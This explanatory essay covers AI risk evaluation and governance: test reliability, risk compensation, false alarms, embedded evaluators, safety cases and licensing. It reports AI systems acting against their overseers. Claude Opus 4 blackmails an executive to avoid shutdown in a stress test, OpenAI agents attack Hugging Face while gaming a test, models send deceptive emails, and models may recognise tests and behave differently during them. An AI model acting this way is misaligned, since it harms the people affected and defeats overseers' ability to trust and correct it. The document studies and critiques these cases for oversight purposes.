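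This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

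The results came out in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating these results as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill at using them were changing. Findings also depend on the type of test. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that AI made novices about four times as accurate on biology tasks done on a computer. Those tasks don't require manual laboratory skill, so both results could be correct.

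The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the laboratory trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance and assessed results without knowing who had used AI, which limited any funder's ability to influence the findings.

Academic tests often use outdated models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, identified more than 18,000 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine and law. The typical paper used models well below the best available at the time of the test, and the gap was growing. Only 18% of the papers available in full text gave the test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many dates. Among the papers that gave a date, the gap was about a third as large. The study did not focus on safety tests, but a policymaker who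 relies on such papers could still underestimate what current models can do.

Developers can allow for future progress by leaving a safety buffer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes choosing a pass mark that indicates a model is still some distance, measured in computing power or months, from a dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart object that this works only if easier abilities appear first and leave enough time to act. A dangerous ability might appear at the same time as its expected warning signs.

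### When safer technology leads to more risk

Even a correct finding that a technology has become safer can increase the total risk if it persuades competitors to use the technology more. This is risk compensation. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper, model it as a race between two states:

1. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and may move up a level after each period.
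2. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build. If it has enough knowledge, it can also choose a weaker version that it understands better.
3. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides.
4. A state at the highest level can deploy the technology with no risk, which gives both states a reason to wait.
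5. A disaster costs each state 1, and losing the race costs the loser e, the "enmity" between them, which is less than 1.

The table uses the paper's parameters for a race in which one state is a level ahead and enmity is 0.3. The last column comes from solving the model's equations.

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
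|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait, and deploy a weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| 19% | The leader deploys a weaker version, and both deploy the most powerful one if they draw level | 10% |
| 15% | Both always deploy the most powerful version | 16% |
| 6% | Both always deploy the most powerful version | 6% |

Reducing the risk of the most powerful version from 25% to 15% roughly quadruples the overall risk, because states that had been waiting now deploy it. Reducing it from 19% to 6% cuts the technology's own risk by about two-thirds but the overall risk by only about a third. Once both states are deploying the most powerful version at every stage, any further reduction in its risk lowers the overall risk.

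*Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that competitors will weaken or reverse the benefit of safety improvements when they aren't already deploying the riskiest technologies. Improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high. States that badly want to win will use a dangerous technology anyway, so making it safer changes their behaviour less.

False reassurance is worse than risk compensation from a real improvement, because the states take more risk while the technology stays just as dangerous. If both states in this example believed the risk was 15% when it was really 25%, they would always deploy the most powerful version. The chance of disaster would be about 27%, compared with 4% if they knew the real risk.

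These results are theoretical, and they assume that the states settle on the safest of the stable outcomes. When AI developers add safeguards and then release a dangerous model, the total risk could rise or fall, depending on how well the safeguards work and what the developers would otherwise have done. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share an improvement until it is large enough to reduce the overall risk, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states will choose it. They don't argue that safety research is generally harmful.

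### When to trust good news

A developer that never trusts a finding of low danger has no reason to test, because no result could persuade it to go ahead. In the first example, holding back all 1,000 systems would stop the 200 dangerous ones, but also 800 that could do useful work. The better test lets 720 of those 800 proceed. A correct finding of low danger should speed up safe work, and it lets a developer concentrate its safety staff on the systems that need them most.

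The acceptable level of remaining risk depends on the possible harm. A 5.3% chance might be acceptable if the danger is a little more spam, but not if it is a loss of control. To reduce it to 1%, the test would have to catch about 96% of dangerous systems. Adding a second, equally good test would reduce it to 1.2% for systems that pass both, if the two tests make independent mistakes. But if a dangerous model can detect both tests, the second may miss it for the same reason as the first, and passing it adds little reassurance.

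A pass is more convincing when the model is far less capable than it would need to be to cause the harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) cites the early language model GPT-2 as a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but predicts that this kind of argument will weaken as AI systems become more capable. A pass is also more convincing if the test makes bad behaviour more likely than ordinary use does, because the rate in the test is then an upper limit on the rate in use. For misuse, testers can gain an advantage over attackers by testing versions of the model without its safety training.

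METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, shows how an assessor can reassure without overclaiming. METR had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and escaping control. It found no important changes in the new model's design or training, and estimated a 50% time horizon of 75 to 350 minutes. It therefore called the model a "low-risk incremental improvement" for those two risks only.

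### What a report must disclose

If a report gives only the result, readers can't tell a well-founded pass from false reassurance. The table lists what else they need to know.

| Possible problem | What the report should disclose |
|---|---|
| The test didn't bring out the model's full ability | The computing budget, tools and number of attempts, and whether scores were still rising at the limit |
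| The model recognised the test | Any signs of recognition, and how the model behaved on similar tasks in realistic conditions |
| The result depends on scoring | Results under each reasonable scoring rule, with margins of error and any excluded attempts |
| The trial was too small | How large an effect it could reliably have detected |
| Newer models have overtaken the result | The exact model version, its settings and the date of the test |
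| The assessor depends on the developer | Who paid, what the assessor could examine and who could block publication |

AISI offers a good example of how to word a result. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resembled those in its test. It also said that its testing understated what frontier models can do. For tests of chemical and biological abilities, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria.

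The share of dangerous systems that a test catches matters a great deal in the worked example, but it is very hard to measure because nobody has a large collection of dangerous frontier models to try a test on. Researchers can deliberately train a model to have a particular fault and check whether the test finds it, but a fault that develops by accident may be harder to detect.

A developer should also state before the test what result would make it hold back and how it will score the attempts. Otherwise, a developer with estimates of 11.3, 71 and over 270 hours could choose whichever lets it continue. Some test details may need to stay private, because training could teach models to do well on published tests without making them safer. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend keeping some test material secret and changing the methods over time.

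## Why do some correct alarms persuade no one?

Developers and states may go ahead with a dangerous system even after someone has raised a correct alarm. They may not believe the alarm, or they may believe it and think that acting on it would mean giving up too much. The two failures look alike from outside. Better evidence can help when they don't believe the alarm, but it would have made no difference to Truman, who accepted his advisers' description of the hydrogen bomb and built it anyway.

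### Telling disbelief from unwillingness

The table lists some evidence that could distinguish them.

| What to look at | If the audience doesn't believe the alarm | If it believes the alarm but won't act |
|---|---|---|
| Its private forecasts of harm | They stay low | They rise |
| Cheap precautions | It skips them | It takes them |
| Its response to better evidence | It may act | It still doesn't act |
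| Its response when acting becomes cheaper, or rivals agree to act too | It still doesn't act | It may act |

A company might believe a warning about its model but keep training because it fears its rivals. It might then pay for extra monitoring, which it would have little reason to do if it doubted the warning. Extra monitoring is an imperfect sign of belief, though, because a company might add it only to please its customers. People with a lot to lose by acting may also talk themselves out of believing a warning, so reducing what they stand to lose could change their beliefs as well as their behaviour.

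### What false alarms do to trust

One reason to disbelieve an alarm is that earlier ones were wrong. Much of the research on this "cry wolf" effect concerns tornadoes, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter found that, other things being equal, tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

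That study measured casualties and couldn't observe whether people had ignored the warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, asked people directly and found no such effect. Across four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents took protective action. Residents' beliefs about that share were unrelated to the real figure, and they overestimated the warnings' accuracy. This suggests that the effect is weak when people don't know the warner's record. But the surveys relied on what people said they did, and people may remember themselves as more careful than they were.

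LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, controlled the number of false alarms in a laboratory. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that 354 people took part and that the cry-wolf effect was significant but moderate. Stating the probability of freezing helped more than slightly reducing the number of false alarms, which made no significant difference.

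*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar result from a game in which players could pay to protect themselves against a larger loss. Flat recommendations to take precautions persuaded fewer players than probabilities did, because a recommendation that sounds certain loses more credibility when it turns out to be wrong. Combining the two worked nearly as well as both separately. AI developers therefore have good reason to attach a probability to phrases such as "cannot rule out", though they would often struggle to estimate one.

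The weight false alarms deserve also depends on how much the precaution costs. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be good, with 75% of warnings proving right, or bad, with only 10% proving right. The first warning has a 42.5% chance of being right. After one false alarm, the next has a 24% chance, and after two, a 15% chance. If a precaution costs a fifth as much as the loss it would prevent, it stops being worth taking after the second false alarm. If it costs a hundredth as much, it is worth taking even if you become certain that the forecaster is bad. Sheltering from a tornado usually takes little effort, while pausing a frontier training run is expensive, so false alarms should weaken the case for a pause more than the case for monitoring.

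People who issue warnings can't wait until they are sure. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American forecasters began requiring stronger evidence before issuing tornado warnings. They raised fewer false alarms but became more likely to miss tornadoes and gave people less time to shelter.

### GPT-2 and the first refusal to release

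In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage in fairly convincing English. OpenAI released a small version and held back the largest because it worried people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. Many researchers mocked the decision. Some called it a publicity stunt, and others objected that they couldn't check the danger without the model. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. By the time it released the full model in November, two researchers had already built a copy, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

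The critics were largely right about GPT-2. Five years later, *Safety Cases* used it as an example of a system too weak to cause a catastrophe. But OpenAI had also argued that developers should practise holding models back before they built more dangerous ones. That argument has held up much better, since both OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their most capable hacking models in 2026.

People who remembered OpenAI withholding GPT-2 had some reason to be sceptical when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, but this time outsiders could check part of the claim. Programmers could inspect and fix a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos had found in FFmpeg, whereas the warning about GPT-2 rested on a guess about whether people would use fluent text in ways that caused serious harm.

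### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", which tested 16 models from several developers. In the best-known experiment, a model managed a fictional company's email, and the messages showed that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

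A month later, *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2025), criticised this kind of evidence. The paper examines claims that AI systems "scheme", or secretly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want, and compares them to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

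Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research relies too heavily on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerates its findings. They point out that Anthropic's supplementary material for the blackmail study acknowledged that the scenario closed off other ways for the model to achieve its goal and put it under strong pressure. The experiment showed that models can produce blackmail, but not how often they would do so in a less contrived situation. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest testing whether the alarming story affects the model's behavior. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying a shutdown order might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and given information that another was better.

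Anthropic designed the experiments as stress tests, and one clear case is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. One result also counts against the idea that Claude was only playing along with a story. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was in a test. Summerfield and colleagues would be cautious about this comparison, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its behaviour.

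The incidents of 2026 answer part of the criticism, because they showed that models do take harmful actions outside invented dramas. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without a story that steered them towards it. In the institute's own tests in July 2026, models with important safeguards turned off also sent deceptive emails to real people. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test, so the attack is little evidence that a model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced.

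Some safety researchers think the stakes justify accepting weaker evidence. Summerfield and colleagues reply that judging evidence by how much is at stake leads to groupthink, and that shoddy studies damage the whole field's credibility. They are right that high stakes don't make scheming more likely, but the higher the stakes, the less likely a danger has to be to justify a precaution. A government could therefore agree with every criticism in their paper and still demand better monitoring.

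### Panic over a graph

In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, and many people reacted with alarm. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that they were overreacting. He pointed out that the figure is for tasks the model completes only half the time. METR's estimate for an 80% success rate was 3.1 hours. The tasks covered only software, where computers can often check whether an answer is correct, and Mythos was close to the existing trend on a broader index of capabilities. Marcus expected it to complete fewer than 20% of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid online work.

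These are good objections to treating the graph as proof that superintelligence is near, and METR's three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol gave further reason for caution. But low reliability is less reassuring about hacking than about ordinary work, because an attacker can usually try again, while a business can't use a system that fails half its customers. At a 50% success rate, three independent attempts have an 87.5% chance of at least one success. Even at a 5% success rate, 45 independent attempts have about a 90% chance.

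Two months after Marcus's essay, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack showed that systems can be dangerous well before they are generally intelligent, so someone who took his essay as a reason to relax about AI in general would have drawn the wrong lesson. Marcus had not claimed that such an attack was impossible, though, and the attack didn't show that AI was close to general intelligence.

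### Warnings that might be advertisements

A company that calls its model dangerous also tells customers that it is powerful. It may also hope for regulation that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. OpenAI gave sceptics some reason for suspicion in 2019, when it created a for-profit company less than a month after announcing GPT-2. According to Futurism, Marcus attributes much of the fear about AI taking people's jobs to propaganda.

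The public is suspicious of AI companies in general. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026) and YouGov, large majorities thought companies promoted AI to gain power and replace workers. Smaller majorities also thought companies wanted to advance science and medicine or make tasks easier. The questions were about why companies promote AI, so the poll doesn't show how many people distrust their warnings.

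A company's warning is more credible if it costs the company more than the publicity is worth. Suppose the publicity is worth $100 million. If the company holds the model back at a cost of $50 million, it profits even if it doesn't believe its own warning. If holding back costs $300 million, it profits only if it expects to avoid more than $200 million of harm to itself. A company that cares only about profit and thinks the danger is invented would therefore not give the warning at the higher cost. A sincere company might not give it either if the harm would fall mostly on other people.

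Outsiders often can't tell how much people sacrificed to give a warning. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos from the public, but it released a related model about two months later, and its shares rose after it announced the November delays. The scientists who warned about mirror life are more convincing because some of them gave up a project they had worked on for years. A company's support for regulation is also more credible when the rules would burden it more than its smaller rivals, as a limit on only the largest training runs would.

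A company can also make its motives matter less by letting people with nothing to gain check the evidence. People could believe that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without trusting OpenAI's motives, because Hugging Face had reported the intrusion first. A company's warning can also be correct even if the company issued it for publicity.

### Does evidence of AI danger change minds?

A single session of reading can change people's views of AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans with no background in AI excerpts from three articles about its dangers, including Anthropic's account of the blackmail experiment. Afterwards, the readers thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing. The data on safety testing were about 37 times as likely if views had changed as if they hadn't,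 and the data on AI's effect on society were over 147,000 times as likely.

The results were inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, a central subject of the articles. The study compared the same people's answers before and after reading and had no control group for this part, so some of the change may have come from answering the questions twice. It also can't separate the effect of the blackmail experiment from that of the other two articles.

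Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk in which Soares argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies continued largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% didn't change their answer. Among the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

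The audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Their views were also extreme to begin with, since 93% already thought reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The pattern still suggests that an argument moves people most when it is new to them, and people who run AI companies or advise governments have probably heard it before.

Neither study tested whether people would support a particular restriction. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did measure policy views, using a randomised experiment with a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Messages about AI's environmental benefits lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. So a short text can change what people want the government to do about AI, unlike the messages about scientific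 consensus on climate change. But a warning of catastrophe might work differently from a message about the environment.

National polls suggest that public disbelief isn't the main obstacle to restraint. In March 2026, before the summer's incidents, 80% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, and three-quarters said businesses and the federal government weren't doing enough to regulate it or be transparent about it (Newsmax, *Quinnipiac Poll*, 2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a September Politico poll in which most respondents believed AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. In October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The polls asked different questions, so they can't show how much the incidents changed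 opinion.

Even people who worry about AI may not want to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in September most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They worried that AI might take jobs but were optimistic about scientific advances in AI.

Much less research covers officials themselves. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, and identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which covered 690 local officials. Surveys like these don't test whether a particular finding of danger changes officials' opinions. National officials' words and actions are some evidence of what they believe. The CIA director's comparison with nuclear weapons suggests that at least some senior officials were alarmed even as the government let Mythos 5 return.

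## What arrangements turn an assessment into a decision?

Officials or executives may believe a warning and still do nothing if nobody has to act on it. Their response can depend heavily on who pays the assessor, who receives the report and who has the power to stop the work. The best field evidence comes from environmental audits of factories in India. AI companies and governments have begun to set up similar arrangements, but as of December 2026, nearly all left the final decision with the developer.

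### Making auditors tell the truth

Industrial plants in the state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether auditors would be more honest if the plants didn't control their pay. Over two years, they compared plants that kept the old system with a randomly chosen group that got a new one:

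1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers measured some of the plants again to check the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. Even if every plant they reported was over the limit, 56% of the plants with clean reports were too. That is close to the 59% rate for all plants, so a clean report gave the regulator almost no information.

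Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, the average plant in the new system would be cleaner than about 58% of plants in the old one. The regulator could already punish plants, so honest readings probably made the threat of punishment more believable. But Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

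A later experiment found that more inspections don't always help much. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with a regulator to double the inspection rate at some plants, choosing the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, perhaps because random visits found few extreme polluters. When the regulator chose for itself, it inspected half the plants less than once a year, but sometimes visited those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations, the inspections it chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though its information was poor. Choosing plants at random therefore wasted inspections, although random choice had been useful for deciding who did an audit.

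These results apply only partly to AI. An engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit, but there is no agreed unit for the danger of an AI system, so an evaluator's work would be harder to check. It might also be easier for a model to detect a test and behave more safely during it than for a plant in Gujarat to detect an inspection and temporarily cut its emissions.

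### Four arrangements for AI

The table shows which of the four steps from danger to restraint each arrangement is mainly meant to repair.

| Arrangement | Step it mainly repairs | Who can say no | What happens after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Measuring the danger and getting people to believe it | The developer | The evaluator reports it, and may publish it |
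| Safety cases before training continues | Changing the decision | The developer's senior managers | Training stops until the managers are satisfied |
| Licensing | Changing the decision | A government agency | The agency blocks or withdraws the system |
| Checks between rivals | Making sure restraint lowers the total risk | Each rival, by ending its own restraint | Others resume racing or impose an agreed penalty |

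### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators inside a company can find dangers that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test models. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where staff use a model.

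In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that employees may share most information with METR, but not the designs of Anthropic's models. Withholding the designs protects valuable secrets, but a new design can make a model harder to monitor.

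Anthropic had already named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but the arrangement resembles the old system in Gujarat. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs, which would remove some of the pressure to please the developer.

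OpenAI's first trial of this kind ran from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

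On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will send six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

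Apollo's terms are better than those of the summer trial. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the missing information affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

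In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's agreements with evaluators because nobody forced the company to make them, but says they fall short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

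Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, so disputes over who may talk to outsiders can affect assessments. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its work on safety cases. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warn that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to work openly with independent organisations. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and committed a "significant breach of trust", and denies dismissing them for raising concerns. Outsiders can't judge who is right without the evidence, but employees will probably tell evaluators less if they are unsure what they are allowed to say.

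A developer can also use the terms of publication to influence what the public learns. Amodei's essay said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it can approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denies seeking approval over whole reports. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it means that the public may learn of a danger only after the developer has decided how to respond.

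Embedded evaluation delays developers little compared with a pause, but it exposes their secrets to more people. Its supporters, including the Trump administration, present it as a way to advance safely without slowing development. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions.

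### Safety cases before training continues

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed a way to give safety findings more weight. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually be as rigorous as a safety case in aviation or nuclear power, but concedes that this is hard because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

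Under OpenAI's proposal, several senior managers would review each training run's safety case, and any of them could veto the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the reviewers would include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

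Requiring a safety case for a training run changes what happens when people are busy or can't agree. The run stops unless the managers agree to continue, whereas after an ordinary warning it continues unless somebody decides to stop it.

Several vetoes help most when their holders judge independently. Suppose each of three managers has a 40% chance of recognising and stopping a dangerous run. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one stops it is 78%. If they all rely on the same analysis and make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 40%. OpenAI's guidelines also call for written dissents, which could bring out different views, but everyone with a veto would still work for a company that wants the run to succeed. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes too.

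A developer can also write a persuasive case for a decision it has already made. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Such an explanation is useful only if someone has the time and incentive to look for its weaknesses.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that a safety case applies only to a given context. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use of the model. In November, though, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage. It said the new requirements slow model releases. Outsiders would need to know which runs the managers rejected, and why, to judge how well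 the vetoes work.

### Licences and the burden of proof

Under a licensing system, someone outside the company can veto a model. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* contrasts how fast AI advances with how slowly political institutions move. The Decoder reports that he wants qualified third parties to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

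Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the tests are poor. The next table compares two rules using the invented tests from the earlier example of false reassurance, in which 200 of 1,000 systems were dangerous. Under the first rule, the agency must prove danger, and may stop a system only if the system is more likely than not to be dangerous. Under the second, the developer must prove safety, and may proceed only if the chance of danger is below 10%.

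| Test and result | Chance of danger | Agency must prove danger | Developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better test, fail | 66.7% | Stops | Stops |
| Better test, pass | 5.3% | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Weaker test, fail | 42.9% | Proceeds | Stops |
| Weaker test, pass | 16.3% | Proceeds | Stops |

Both rules lead to the same decisions with the better test. With the weaker one, the first rule lets all 200 dangerous systems proceed, and the second stops all 800 safe ones. A licence therefore gives developers a strong reason to improve the tests, but it can stop many safe systems until they do.

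An agency may also come to depend on the companies it regulates, because they employ most of the experts. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. An AI agency could face worse shortages of expertise, and large companies could press for tests that only they could afford. If a licence were required only for release, a company could also use a dangerous model internally without one. Amodei later proposed a wait before a model helps to improve its successors, which would deal with part of that problem.

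The United States had no such licence by December 2026. The European Commission can order a model's withdrawal, but developers don't need its permission before they begin training.

Some American states have turned to the courts instead. Mowshowitz reports that Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approved its safeguards. California has also sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that the state says showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A judge can order a company to stop even if its managers and the federal government disagree. But a lawsuit usually begins after something has gone wrong, and the state has to make the case against the company.

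### Checks between rivals

A national licence can slow every company in one country, but it can't show that a foreign rival has slowed down too. Satellites and inspectors could look for large data centres and estimate their electricity use. But the same chips can train a new model or serve customers with an old one, so inspectors would also need trustworthy records of what the chips had done. Developers and governments would want to provide those records without revealing how their models work.

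Imperfect inspections could still help. In the earlier example of a race with a 50% risk of catastrophe, holding back is the better choice only if you are at least 67% sure that your rival will too. Suppose you start out 50% sure, and honest rivals always pass inspection. If inspections catch 80% of cheats, a clean result raises your confidence to 83%, which is enough. If they catch only 40%, your confidence rises to 62.5%, and racing is still better. When the risk was 20%, racing was better even against a rival certain to hold back, so inspections would also need to be backed by penalties.

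For now, companies mostly have to take one another's word. OpenAI has published figures for its models' progress on perplexity to encourage a common measure, but InfoCom reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. An evaluator that worked inside several companies could tell each of them whether the others were keeping to the same standard. METR could perhaps do this, since it has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would ban an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets and make it harder to compare companies.

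Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. The body could set common tests, but competitors that agree to slow down may risk violating antitrust law, which restricts agreements not to compete. He argues that this problem goes away if they are responding to a law or a lawsuit. Arrangements between countries are even less developed. The United States and China have agreed to talk and to set up an incident channel, but not to inspect each other's AI training.

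### Advice and authority

The auditors in Gujarat couldn't close a factory, but they gave accurate information to a regulator that could and that had no factory of its own to protect. Evaluators inside AI companies also give advice, but to the developer first and then mostly to the public.

A developer will often act on such advice if it can fix the problem quickly, as OpenAI says it did after the summer trial, though OpenAI also had its own reasons to want monitoring that worked. Such advice would be harder to follow if fixing the problem required a year's delay. The developer would have to weigh the finding against everything it expected to lose to its competitors. An outside agency would not bear that loss if it refused to let the developer proceed.

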